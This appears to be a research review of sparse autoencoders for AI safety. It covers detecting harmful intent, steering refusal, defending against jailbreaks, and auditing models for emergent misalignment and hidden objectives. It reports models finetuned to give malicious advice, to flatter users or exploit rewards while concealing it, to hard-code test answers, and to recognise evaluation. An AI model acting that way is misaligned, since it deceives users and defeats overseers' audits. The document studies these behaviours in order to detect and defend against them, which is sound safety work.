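Running a linear probe on the same prompts would help. If the probe still detects harmful intent but the latent is inactive, the activations contain the information and the latent misses it. If both fail, the model may not have represented the request as harmful, or the probe may have learned the same words as the latent. Both tests should use the threshold a monitor would use and report the share of prompts on which the latent fails, since a few counterexamples don't make a monitor useless.

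### What a measure of isolation would need

A quality score can support a claim of isolation only if it starts with a named concept and counts the cases that the latents miss. For harmful intent, researchers would measure the share of harmful requests that activate the chosen latents, separately for each kind of harm, because an average could hide a complete failure on one kind. They would also measure how often harmless requests with similar wording activate those latents. They would have to choose the latents and thresholds in advance and include prompts from unfamiliar sources.

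Karvonen and colleagues distinguish completeness, where a small set of latents captures the whole concept, from isolation, where different concepts have different latents. One could test completeness by setting the chosen latents to zero and training a new probe to find harmful intent in what remains of the activation. If the probe succeeds, the latents held only part of the concept. The remaining activation must include the reconstruction error, since Google DeepMind's results suggest that the error contains some of the information. If the latents are also isolated, probes for related but harmless concepts, such as violence in news reports, should work as well as before. A claim that the latents can be used to control the model would also require testing its responses.

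The score itself needs checking too. On artificial data, an SAE with the true concepts should score highest, and on real activations, trained SAEs should clearly beat frozen ones. Researchers should also repeat the training. When Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE three times each, a different variant scored highest on single-latent probing each time.

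## Steering refusal and resisting jailbreaks with SAE latents

A monitor only has to read a model's activations, but a developer who wants to control the model with an SAE has to make its answers safer by changing latents, without making it worse at other tasks. Some attempts have seriously damaged the model's performance, while others have worked clearly better than ordinary steering. The results depend largely on how researchers chose the latents.

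### Amplifying a refusal latent

In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) studied Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft chat model, using an SAE with 24,576 latents trained on the model's sixth layer. They asked the model for a manual on making Molotov cocktails, which it refused to write, and found fewer than 100 latents that were active on at least two tokens of the refusal. They then held each of these latents at a high value while the model answered a sample of 250 prompts, and chose the one that most consistently increased refusals of harmful requests.

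The table compares two settings of this latent with a system prompt that told the model to consider safety before answering. Wild Guard is a collection of harmful and harmless prompts, many of them adversarial. MMLU contains multiple-choice exam questions, and GSM8K contains school maths problems.

| | No steering | Latent held at 10 | Latent held at 12 | System prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful Wild Guard prompts refused | 58.3% | 90.7% | 96.0% | 69.5% |
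| Harmless Wild Guard prompts refused | 6.0% | 40.6% | 68.4% | 18.1% |
| Success rate of multi-turn jailbreaks | 55.9% | 42.7% | 32.6% | 29.4% |
| Accuracy on MMLU | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% | 68.0% |
| Accuracy on GSM8K | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% | 83.5% |

Steering made the model much safer on single prompts, but at the higher setting the model refused most harmless prompts and scored little above the 25% expected from guessing on MMLU. The system prompt stopped slightly more of the multi-turn jailbreaks, with almost no loss of accuracy.

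Unsurprisingly, amplifying a refusal latent causes unnecessary refusals. The drop in accuracy is harder to explain, because O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals among the answers to the benchmark questions. On MMLU, the steered model chose answer C far more often than any other. The researchers suggest that latents involved in refusal may be entangled with the model's general abilities. If so, the latent fails the test of control, because changing it also changes unrelated behaviour.

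However, the damage may have little to do with refusal. When the researchers amplified a latent for Western philosophy instead, accuracy sometimes fell even further, and the model claimed that Alan Turing had created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. The arithmetic of steering suggests why. Holding latent i at a value c changes the activation by

$$(c - z_i)\,d_i$$

where zᵢ is the latent's normal value and dᵢ its direction. A latent is inactive on most tokens, so this adds nearly the same large vector c·dᵢ everywhere, including in the middle of a maths problem. The later layers then have to work with activations unlike those they were trained on. A large enough push in almost any direction might do similar harm, and comparing the latent with a random direction of the same length would help to tell general disruption from entanglement.

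In a similar experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, steering raised refusals of harmful Wild Guard prompts from 59.8% to 80.0% but lowered MMLU accuracy from 68.0% to 59.1%. O'Brien and colleagues suggest steering only when a separate classifier flags a prompt, which would leave most harmless prompts unsteered but make the defence depend on the classifier.

### Choosing latents by what they do

The latents that respond to a concept in the input may not be the ones that produce it in the output. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured the two roles separately, using Gemma 2 2B and 9B and SAEs with about 16,000 latents. To find the 20 tokens that each latent's direction most favours, they first multiplied the direction by the matrix the model uses to turn its final activation into token predictions.

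A latent's input score is the share of the tokens that most strongly activate it that are also on this list. For its output score, the researchers amplify the latent while the model reads a neutral phrase, "In my experience,", and check whether a token from the list becomes a likely continuation:

$$S_{out} = P_{after} - P_{before}, \qquad P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p$$

Here p is the probability of the highest-ranked token from the list, r is that token's rank among all tokens, and |V| is the vocabulary size. If amplification raises the token's probability from almost zero to 0.8, the output score is about 0.8.

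Latents rarely had both a high input score and a high output score. Those in early layers tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, while those in the last third of the model showed the reverse. One latent in layer 8 was active on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82. Amplifying it slightly did nothing, and amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A latent in layer 22 had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it produced a fluent sentence about a girl's messy hair.

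This is a problem for the idea that one latent could both detect a concept and control it. But the scores only measure effects on particular tokens, so they may miss latents whose effects are more abstract. Refusal can be worded in many ways, so a latent that made the model more cautious might not favour any single token.

Arad and colleagues then repeated the test on *AxBench*, where SAE latents had steered poorly, after dropping latents with low output scores. In the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, this filtering raised the average steering score from 0.293 to 0.546 on layer 20, a factor of about 1.9, and from 0.387 to 0.470 on layer 31, a factor of about 1.2. Prompting scored about 1.07 on both. The paper describes the improvement as two- to threefold because it compares the filtered scores with the lower scores that Wu and colleagues had reported.

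Dropping a latent also drops its concept from the average, so the filter shows which concepts an SAE can steer towards but doesn't find better latents for the others. A developer who needs to control responses to harmful requests can't switch to an easier concept. Choosing latents by their effects might not have helped O'Brien and colleagues either, because they had already picked the latent that most increased refusals. They chose the sixth layer because the SAE's training loss was lowest there, so a later layer might have worked better.

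*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that selecting only the latents whose activity most closely tracks a behaviour was suboptimal across several tasks and steering methods. Latents whose directions resembled that of a linear probe tended to steer about equally well, so a ranking could leave out useful latents when a concept is split across several.

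### Comparing a request with and without a jailbreak

The best evidence that SAEs can help control a model comes from Assogba and colleagues at Apple and ETH Zurich. Their method, Context-Conditioned Delta Steering (CC-Delta), compares a harmful request on its own with the same request inside a jailbreak. A token's activation depends partly on the text before it, so the jailbreak can change which latents are active on the words of the request.

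For each pair of prompts, CC-Delta averages each latent over the tokens of the request, both with and without the jailbreak, and subtracts the first average from the second. It discards latents that differ in more than 95% of pairs, since these probably reflect formatting. It then uses a Wilcoxon signed-rank test to check whether each remaining latent tends to change in a consistent direction, correcting for the tens of thousands of latents tested. It ranks the latents that pass by the size of their median change relative to the variability of that change, and keeps the top n.

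To defend the model, CC-Delta moves these latents back towards their values without the jailbreak. If Δᵢ is the average difference for latent i and S is the set of selected latents, the change on every ordinary token is

$$z_i' = z_i + \alpha\,\Delta_i \quad \text{for } i \in S$$

A developer can adjust both the steering strength α and the number of latents steered. Assogba and colleagues found that effective defence often took tens to hundreds of latents, and suggest that earlier studies got poor results partly because they changed only a few. Even if all these latents were related to harm, a concept spread across so many would be only weakly isolated.

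The researchers learned the settings from five jailbreaks that contain the original request word for word. They tested them on those five, on seven others, six of which rewrite the request, and on a thirteenth that adapts to the model it attacks. They mainly compared their method with dense steering, which adds, at the same layer, the average difference between the original activations for plain requests and those for jailbreaks.

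The table gives a safety score, where 100 means the responses contain no useful harmful content. The settings could reduce knowledge, instruction following or fluency by at most 10 points for the twelve fixed attacks and at most 25 points for the adaptive attack.

| Model | Twelve attacks: no defence | Dense steering | CC-Delta | Adaptive attack: no defence | Dense steering | CC-Delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
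| Gemma 2 2B | 53.9 | 60.4 | 63.3 | 22.0 | 48.4 | 67.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 56.2 | 70.1 | 70.5 | 19.4 | 22.4 | 34.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5 | 67.4 | 74.1 | 17.3 | 18.3 | 66.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 53.3 | 57.3 | 70.4 | 17.3 | 27.5 | 62.9 |

CC-Delta did better than dense steering on all four models, although the difference on Gemma 2 9B was tiny for the fixed attacks. On that model, dense steering did better against the jailbreaks used for training, and CC-Delta's advantage came from unfamiliar ones. Google DeepMind had hoped to find the same pattern in detection, but sparse probes did worse on unfamiliar prompts.

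The limits on lost ability matter because a model that produces nonsense also scores as safe. With no limit, CC-Delta reached a safety score of 98.9 on Gemma 2 9B, but the model's fluency fell to zero. Within the limits, the main side effect was worse instruction following, and the model usually retained more of its knowledge than in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment.

CC-Delta has an advantage over dense steering, but it isn't always the best available defence. A prompt reminding Llama to behave responsibly raised its safety score on the twelve attacks to 77.3 with no measurable loss of ability. On Qwen, a finetuning method called latent adversarial training was safer and less damaging than CC-Delta with the 10-point limit, though it used about twice as much training data.

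OpenAI's moderation filter, applied to incoming prompts, scored between 79 and 84 on the twelve attacks and between 36 and 39 on the adaptive one. With damage limited to 10 points, CC-Delta scored lower than the filter on every model in both tests. It can outscore the filter if a developer accepts more damage. But the comparison favors the filter because it assumes that the filter never blocks a harmless prompt.

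### One vector for every token

Once a developer has fixed the latents and the strength, CC-Delta no longer needs the SAE. The method decodes the changed latents and adds back the reconstruction error, so everything cancels except the change itself:

$$\tilde h = \hat h + \alpha \sum_{i \in S} \Delta_i d_i + (h - \hat h) = h + v, \qquad v = \alpha \sum_{i \in S} \Delta_i d_i$$

The vector v is the same for every token and every prompt. Assogba and colleagues confirmed that adding it directly gives the same activations as running the SAE, up to rounding error. Running the SAE took 13 to 29 times as long.

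So CC-Delta and dense steering both add one dense vector to the activations, but the vectors differ in direction and length. If S contained every latent, v would be proportional to the average difference between two sets of reconstructions. This would be close to the dense steering vector if both methods averaged over the same tokens. The SAE splits that difference into thousands of terms so that a statistical test can remove most of them.

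Experiments on Llama support this account. Removing either token matching or the statistical test worsened the balance between safety and ability, and removing both made the model safe but nearly useless. Token matching did not help dense steering, whose safety score no longer improved with greater steering strength. The SAE decomposition therefore seems to have been useful, at least on this model.

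An SAE can help find a useful direction even if its latents don't represent concepts that people would recognise. Assogba and colleagues did not choose latents by their descriptions, and most of the selected latents have puzzling ones. On Llama, the description of the top-ranked latent is about legal restrictions on speech, which might be relevant, but others in the top 25 are about musicians, healthy drinks and Java classes. Among 13 Gemma Scope SAEs tested at the same layer, neither L0 nor reconstruction quality consistently predicted how well the defence worked.

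### What the selected latents respond to

Lin and colleagues audited CC-Delta in August 2026 with a measure called feature nonlocality, which describes how much of the preceding text affects a latent. They change the input vector xₜ of each earlier token slightly and calculate how strongly the latent's value z responds. They then convert these influences into shares and take the entropy:

$$J_t = \left\lVert \frac{\partial z}{\partial x_t} \right\rVert^2, \qquad p_t = \frac{J_t}{\sum_s J_s}, \qquad H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

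H is zero if a single token has all the influence, and 3 bits if eight tokens have equal influence. A latent's nonlocality is the average of H over texts on which the latent is strongly active, usually with 128 tokens of context, which allows a maximum of 7 bits. In Gemma 2 2B, a latent for the name "Robert" had a nonlocality of about 1 bit, and one for expressions of uncertainty had about 5 bits.

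Nonlocality is only a rough guide to how abstract a latent is. Among 100 latents associated with reasoning, those with higher nonlocality were less likely to respond to inserted words, with rank correlations between −0.39 and −0.46 depending on the layer. Nonlocality correlated more weakly, at 0.27, with whether a latent stayed active after the text was paraphrased. A latent could also depend on a long passage but track something trivial, such as the passage's formatting.

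When Lin and colleagues repeated CC-Delta's selection, 21 of the 25 chosen latents were active almost exclusively on the first token of the plain harmful request. These 21 latents also had a nonlocality of zero, but that is less informative than where they were active, because a latent at the first position has no earlier text to draw on and so has zero nonlocality by definition.

CC-Delta's comparison doesn't control for the request's position in the prompt. The words of the request stay the same, but text placed before them moves them away from the start. A latent that responds to the start of a text will then change consistently, whether or not the added text is a jailbreak. The 95% filter should have removed any latent that is active at the start of every request, so these latents probably respond only to some openings, perhaps to particular first words. Adding harmless text of the same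 length before the plain requests would be a simple control.

Lin and colleagues also steered with the two groups separately. They tested 404 harmful requests inside a jailbreak they had not used to select the latents.

| What they added | Length of the vector | Requests successfully defended |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 51.1% |
| All 25 latents | 3.19 | 88.7% |
| 21 positional latents | 2.04 | 91.1% |
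| 4 latents that respond to content | 2.40 | 50.4% |
| Random direction | 2.04 | 63.0% |
| Random direction | 3.19 | 77.5% |

Of the two groups, only the positional latents improved resistance. The random directions also helped, and the longer one achieved about 70% of the gain from all 25 latents, so much of that gain may come from disturbing the activations rather than from anything the latents represent. The positional latents still did far better than a random vector of the same length. Lin and colleagues compare the positional latents to attention sinks, early tokens that absorb much of a model's attention regardless of their meaning, but leave the mechanism to future work.

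The audit doesn't directly show that CC-Delta works this way on the models Assogba and colleagues reported results for, which were two Gemma 2 models, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Lin and colleagues say they used the same model, but they name it as DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a relative of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that was further trained for reasoning. They did use SAEs from the same collection at the same layer. They also tested steering on only one jailbreak and did not report fluency or general ability.

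Some indirect evidence suggests that the result carries over to the original Llama model. Of the top 25 latents that Assogba and colleagues list, 19 were never active on the request inside a jailbreak. On the plain requests, each of the 19 had an average value between 10.7 and 11.2. Such similar averages would be surprising if the latents represented 19 different aspects of harmful requests, but would make sense if most of them responded to something as simple as the start of the prompt. Assogba and colleagues interpret the list as a sign that jailbreaks suppress latents normally active on harmful requests. Nobody has published a similar audit of the Gemma or Qwen latents, which could be different.

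### Control without a representation of harm

A constant vector can make a model safer without carrying any information about which requests are harmful. Suppose a model refuses whenever some internal score is above zero. A plain harmful request scores 3, the same request in a jailbreak scores −1, a harmless question that sounds dangerous scores −1.5, and an ordinary question scores −4. Adding a vector that raises every score by 2 makes the model refuse the jailbreak, now at 1, while it still answers the ordinary question. The model also refuses the harmless question that sounds dangerous, much as Phi-3 Mini began to refuse harmless prompts.

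In this example, the model's own score separates the jailbreak from the ordinary question, and the added vector only moves the threshold for refusal. The vector could come from a latent for harm, for apologies or for the first token of a prompt. Successful steering doesn't show which, because the same vector is added whatever the prompt asks for.

Zhao and colleagues found that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately, so a latent that reliably causes refusals may not represent harm. O'Brien and colleagues identified the latent they amplified from the text of a refusal, so it may well represent refusal instead. Asking the steered model whether a harmless request could cause harm, as Zhao and colleagues did, would be a better test than counting refusals.

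Improvements after steering also need to be compared with the results of steering randomly chosen latents. In a separate experiment on mathematics, Lin and colleagues amplified the 20% of latents with the highest nonlocality and raised accuracy by 4.6 points, while amplifying a random 20% raised it by 3.6 points. Without the random group, readers could easily have concluded from the 4.6-point gain that the chosen latents carry out the model's reasoning.

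Even when the chosen latents work clearly better than random ones, researchers still need to check when they activate naturally. Latents that represent harmful intent should activate on harmful requests anywhere in a prompt. The 21 positional latents don't do this, no matter how well they protect the model.

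## Finding hidden objectives and misaligned personas

In the experiments on detection and control, researchers named a concept first and then looked for latents that matched it. Someone auditing a model for unknown faults can't name the concept in advance and has no labelled examples for training a linear probe. An SAE at least supplies a list of candidates to examine. OpenAI researchers used such a list to find a likely explanation for a puzzling change in a model.

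### The toxic persona latent

Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that finetuning GPT-4o to write insecure code made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, which they called emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI produced the same effect by finetuning on incorrect advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice listed robbing a bank first. Someone who knew only the training data would struggle to guess which concept had changed inside the model.

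Wang and colleagues used an SAE with 2.1 million latents, trained on GPT-4o's middle-layer activations on ordinary pretraining text. They ran the original and finetuned models on 44 prompts that tend to bring out misbehaviour and averaged each latent's activation over all tokens except the system message. They subtracted the original model's average from the finetuned model's to find the 1,000 latents that had increased most. They steered GPT-4o with each of these and kept the ten that caused the most misalignment while leaving at least 90% of responses coherent. Subtracting these ten latents from misaligned models' activations made the models behave better.

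The most effective latent activated on quotes from morally questionable characters and on jailbreaks that tell a model to play a character. Wang and colleagues called it the "toxic persona" latent, and adding it made GPT-4o answer like a comically evil villain. Many of the other nine latents were related to sarcasm. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many characters during pretraining, and that finetuning on bad advice amplifies the characters who would give such advice, along with their other habits.

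The increase in this latent's activation perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones, but this test is weaker than it sounds because the researchers had ranked the latents using nine of those misaligned models. A version of GPT-4o finetuned to cheat on coding tasks is better evidence because it wasn't used in the selection. It scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but the latent was more active in it than in a comparison model, and it behaved more deceptively on other tests.

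The latent also gave an early sign of bad training data. When Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect answers in the training data, its activity rose substantially with only 5% bad data, while the misalignment score was still 0%. Misaligned answers appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and at 75% for code. The rise at 5% is a useful warning about the data, but it would be a false alarm if used to judge the model, unless the test missed some of the model's faults.

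An auditor who watched only the toxic persona latent could also miss misbehaviour. Finetuning GPT-4o on answers written by people made it give some misaligned responses, mixed with many incoherent ones, but barely activated the latent. Wang and colleagues think this is a different phenomenon, and the misalignment was negligible once they excluded the less coherent models.

### Replication in open-weight models

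Arditi and Chen (2025), in *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models*, partially replicated the result in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, which they finetuned on bad medical advice. Their SAEs had 131,072 latents. They measured the change in average activations at the last token before the model's response, then selected the 200 latents whose directions best matched it. They narrowed these to ten in each model by reading descriptions and testing the effects of steering. The chosen latents included ones for jailbreak personas, manipulation and fictional villains. Setting the ten to zero considerably reduced misaligned responses but did not eliminate them.

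The list of top latents was fairly stable. When Arditi and Chen finetuned Llama three times with different random seeds, 145 of the top 200 latents were the same each time, including all ten they had picked. In Qwen, 158 were the same, including five of the ten.

In Llama, many of the ten latents also became more active after finetuning on good medical advice, although usually by less, which puzzled Arditi and Chen. They suggest, with very little confidence, that chat training suppresses these latents and that any finetuning slightly weakens that suppression. An auditor would therefore need to compare a suspect model with a harmlessly finetuned one, because even the harmless one could look suspicious when compared only with the original model.

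Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, made this comparison in four models, finetuning each on good and bad advice from the same domain. They read the descriptions of the latents that differed most and chose about 30 per model to steer with. The table gives the highest share of misaligned responses they got by steering with a single latent while keeping incoherent responses to at most 10%.

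| Model | Latents tried | Latents that caused misalignment | Highest misalignment from one latent | Highest misalignment from finetuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | 62.1% | 35.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | 35.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 4 | 24.6% | 22.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 25 | 5 | 16.3% | 24.6% |

They also steered three of the models with 50 latents drawn at random from the 200 that had increased most, to rule out a general effect of disturbing the model. The highest misalignment rate for each random latent averaged between 0.06% and 0.20%, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the chosen latents. Reading the descriptions therefore helped to find latents that caused misalignment, even though most of the chosen latents did nothing. The size of a latent's increase did not predict how well it steered, so comparing the models produced a shortlist but not a useful ranking.

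For Gemma 2, Vetter and colleagues used the same chat model and layer as Google DeepMind's test on harmful intent, with an SAE from the same collection. The three strongest latents each produced a different kind of misaligned answer, such as declarations about ruling the world or rigid views on gender. An SAE can evidently have latents that strongly influence harmful behaviour even if no single latent reliably detects harmful requests.

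### Why an unreliable latent can still be a good clue

A monitor has to judge each prompt separately, whereas a comparison of two models averages over many tokens. Suppose that a concept is present on a share p of tokens, and that its latent is active on a share r of those, with an average value of a. Activity on unrelated text adds b to the latent's overall average, which is then r·a·p + b. If finetuning changes only how common the concept is, the difference between the two models is

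$$r\,a\,(p_{after} - p_{before})$$

When latent activity is compared before and after a change, the activity on unrelated text cancels out, and missing some instances only makes the difference smaller. If villainous language increases from 0.1% of tokens to 10%, the activity it causes in a latent that misses 80% of it still rises 100-fold. The same latent would be a poor monitor because it would miss most villainous passages.

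Averaging stops working when the behaviour is rare. If a finetuned model misbehaves on one prompt in 100,000, a set of 44 prompts will almost certainly include none that trigger the behaviour, and the latent's average activation will hardly change.

The latent also only needs to suggest a hypothesis that researchers can test by other means. The question-mark latent in Google DeepMind's data was useful in this way. In another example, Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most activated the misalignment latents and found many about villains, domination and abuse. This suggested that such documents could cause emergent misalignment, but finetuning on lightly cleaned versions of them did not reliably do so. After finetuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same documents, Gemma 3 gave misaligned responses 10.4% of the time, compared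 with 4.0% when the source documents were random. Both the subject matter and the form of the text therefore mattered.

### Discovering concepts and acting on them

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use this contrast to explain in general where SAEs are useful. They argue that the large negative studies tested tasks in which researchers specify a concept and then detect it or steer with it. In the successful cases, researchers use the SAE to find out which concept is relevant. The concept can be a familiar one, as long as they did not already know it was relevant.

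Their main example is a study of news headlines by Movva and colleagues. The researchers trained an SAE on numerical representations of headlines, selected latents that predicted how much engagement a headline received, and had a language model describe them. A hypothesis might be that headlines about protests receive more engagement. A researcher can then label the headlines for that concept directly, without the latent. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model or using topic models.

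Peng and colleagues point out that this last step catches unreliable latents, whereas in detection and steering their errors directly affect the result. This is correct for concepts that the SAE surfaces, but there is no hypothesis to check if the SAE has no latent for the relevant concept or if the latent's description is misleading.

The account also doesn't explain the favourable results on known concepts. Rakuten was looking for personal data and Anthropic for biological misuse, both known in advance, yet latents helped in both cases on some data. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that such results are increasing and say they don't mean to rule them out. Their distinction may apply better to individual steps than to whole tasks. For example, the jailbreak defence CC-Delta dealt with a known problem but used the SAE to find which components of the activation to change.

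A harder test for the account is whether SAEs beat simple alternatives when the concept really is unknown.

### A language model as the baseline

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*. They adapted an SAE method by Jiang and colleagues, which Peng and colleagues cite as a practical example of discovery. The method passes two models' responses through a third model with an SAE and identifies latents that are active more often on one model's responses than on the other's. As a baseline, a language model described the differences between pairs of responses, which the researchers then grouped and summarised.

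Both methods proposed differences between models based on responses to 1,000 real user prompts, and a language model then checked the proposals on 500 new prompts. Across three pairs of models, the two methods' proposals were about equally accurate and interesting, and applied about equally often. The baseline usually described behaviour at a more useful level. For example, when a preview version of Gemini began to use more tables, the baseline reported tables, while the SAE method reported more pipe and hyphen characters. In a model finetuned on risky financial advice, both methods found harmful advice, but only the baseline reported that the average response had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68.

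Neither method found the most subtle planted behaviour, an assumption that the user is female. The finetuned model never stated this assumption in its responses, so methods that used only the responses could not find it. Kempf and colleagues think the model's own activations might have revealed it. Their study is therefore evidence about using SAEs to analyse text, and does not directly test OpenAI's method of comparing activations.

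### Auditing games

In an auditing game, researchers train a hidden behaviour into a model and ask investigators to find it. Marks and colleagues ran one in 2025 with a model trained to exploit flaws in its reward and hide that it did so. Three of the four teams found the hidden objective. A team's success doesn't show how much any one tool, such as an SAE, contributed, and a team can't play the same game again once it knows the answer.

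In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) solved the second problem by using an AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, which can start afresh as often as needed. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests, and not to confess to it. The investigator could always chat with the model, and was given one extra tool in each condition. It had 16 attempts per model and tool, and an attempt succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

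With chat alone, the investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. That tool used another language model to write many text openings, which the target model then continued outside its usual chat format. SAEs provided little benefit on any type of target model.

Two cases show how an SAE can help and how it can fail. One model expressed scepticism about AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. In one set of 16 attempts, the investigator identified this once with chat alone and eight times with the SAE, whose latents for regulation and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy. Two of the prompting-based tools succeeded 15 times each. Another model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the test answers. The SAE showed a latent for the format of competitive programming problems, which was a good clue, but the investigator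 asked general questions about puzzles and coding and didn't find the behaviour.

This result is evidence against the idea that SAEs excel whenever the concept is unknown, but the set-up may have put them at a disadvantage. The SAE tool listed the latents most active on 50 general prompts, without comparing them with the latents active in the model before it acquired the behaviour. OpenAI's researchers had that comparison, which removed the many latents that are active in any conversation. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could reveal good evidence and still not help, because the investigator ignored the evidence, followed false leads or drew the wrong conclusion. A more capable investigator might make better use of the same latents.

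### What discovery leaves out

An auditor can test each hypothesis an SAE suggests, but can't tell from those tests how many problems the SAE missed. Kempf and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their evaluation, which scores only the differences a method reports.

OpenAI's study avoided much of this difficulty because Wang and colleagues already knew that the models misbehaved, had prompts that brought out the behaviour and could grade it automatically. When they ranked latents on the finetuning data alone, the toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were still among the top 100. But they needed to know what misbehaviour to look for when they tested which latents caused it.

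Researchers can estimate an auditor's miss rate by planting known behaviours in copies of the model and counting how many the auditor finds. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow finetuning tends to leave unusually clear traces in activations, so this estimate may be too low. Another option is to compare the problems that two methods find. If one finds ten, the other finds eight, and four are found by both, the usual estimate of the total is 10 × 8 / 4 = 20, of which the two have found 14. This assumes that a problem missed by one method is no more likely than any other to be missed by the second. If both tend to miss behaviour that the model rarely shows, as happened with the assumption about the user's gender, the true total will be higher.

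### SAEs in developers' own audits

Anthropic has used several methods to examine internal activity in the safety assessments it publishes with new models. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) compares the model's internal representations during training and describes experiments that suppressed representations of evaluation awareness, the model's recognition that someone may be testing it. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) lists three methods that Anthropic tried as practical tools for investigating the model's behaviour: SAE latents; attribution graphs, which trace how internal units influence one another and the output; and activation oracles, which are language models that answer questions about activations.

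Anthropic also used an SAE to study Claude Mythos Preview, which it released to a limited group in April 2026. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a set of notes by an outside reader, Anthropic trained this SAE on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model, using a version from partway through its later training. Anthropic used gradients to identify the important latents. The latents' descriptions include "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing".

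Such descriptions are useful leads, but they can overstate what the latents represent. A latent described as "avoiding suspicion" might be active because the model is hiding something, or because the text contains words common in stories about concealment. Gradients don't distinguish between these explanations, and in Tiwari and colleagues' experiment on truth, the latents with the largest gradients had only a small effect on the model's answers.

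Two comparisons would show how much such a latent adds to an audit. Auditors could suppress it and check whether the behaviour changes more than when they suppress other active latents of similar strength. Vetter and colleagues made this kind of comparison when they steered with random latents. Auditors could also give the same transcripts to a person or a language model without access to the latents. If the concealment is spotted as often without the latents as with them, the latent may help explain the behaviour, but the auditors didn't need it to find the problem.

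Similar comparisons would be useful for newer methods that describe activations directly in words. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested one such method on auditing tasks, including revealing when a misleading hint had influenced a model. They had to modify the method so that it made fewer false claims, and found that training it for longer sometimes made it worse at auditing.

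## What a failure would mean for interpretability

SAEs are one method in interpretability, the study of how models work internally. Researchers had hoped that SAEs would find concepts people can understand, so one could take their failure on harmful intent as a sign that interpretability will not deliver such concepts at all. That argument needs five claims:

1. Current SAEs do not isolate harmful intent.
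2. Better SAEs would not isolate it either.
3. If SAEs cannot find a concept as a distinct unit, no other method can.
4. What is true of harmful intent is true of most concepts people want to monitor or control.
5. Interpretability can deliver a concept only by finding it as a distinct unit.

For detection, the evidence that current SAEs do not isolate harmful intent is fairly good, although it comes from a handful of models. It is unclear whether better SAEs would also fail. Matryoshka SAEs greatly reduced feature absorption on first-letter tasks, but Bussmann and colleagues did not test them on harmful content.

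If SAEs fail to isolate harmful intent, that is weak evidence that all other interpretability methods will fail too. A linear probe detects harmful intent in the same activations, so the activations do contain the information. But researchers had to label prompts for harmful intent to train the probe, so finding the concept this way is not much of a discovery.

Generalising from harmful intent to other concepts is also risky. Some latents come close to isolating Arabic script, and others strongly influence misaligned behaviour. Harmful intent may be harder to isolate than most concepts because it depends on what a person wants to do with an answer, which the prompt may not state.

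Finally, researchers can understand a concept even if the model does not represent it as a single unit. Suppose a model treats a request as harmful whenever the request combines a dangerous subject with a demand for instructions. Researchers who found those two parts and the rule for combining them would understand how the model represents harm, even though they would never find a single latent for it.

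So the broad conclusion does not follow from Google DeepMind's result. How far the result should lower expectations depends on why the SAEs failed.

### Three readings of the failure

The model may have one or a few clean units for harmful intent that SAE training fails to find. Experiments on artificial activations make this plausible, because SAEs fell short of linear probes even when researchers knew the true concepts. If so, the fault lies in the SAE, and fixing its known flaws should make latents better at detecting harmful requests in unfamiliar prompts. Smith and colleagues recommend that researchers pick a known flaw, work out why it occurs, change the training to fix it and check that it has shrunk, instead of just trying to reconstruct activations better with fewer latents.

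The SAE may instead have worked well and found concepts that differ from ours. A commenter on the Google DeepMind post called the model's version "schmarmful intent" and imagined that it had a correlation of 0.98 with harmful intent as the datasets define it. If half the prompts are harmful and the two concepts differ equally often in each direction, they disagree on one prompt in 100. That would be hard to notice on familiar prompts, but the two concepts might disagree on a much larger share of jailbreaks. A sparse probe built on the model's concept would then misclassify those jailbreaks, while a linear probe could use other information to match the human labels.

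The commenter thinks interpretability should study the model's own concept, and compares the situation to a general whose foreign recruits have a slightly different idea of honour. Understanding their idea helps the general predict how they will fight, but doesn't necessarily help make them fight honourably by the general's standards. The commenter therefore suggests testing latents on the model's behaviour instead of on dataset labels, for example by predicting whether the model will refuse after reading part of a prompt. Refusal alone would be too narrow a test, because Zhao and colleagues found that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal. Researchers could also ask the model whether each request could cause harm, and check whether the latents predict its answer when it differs from the label.

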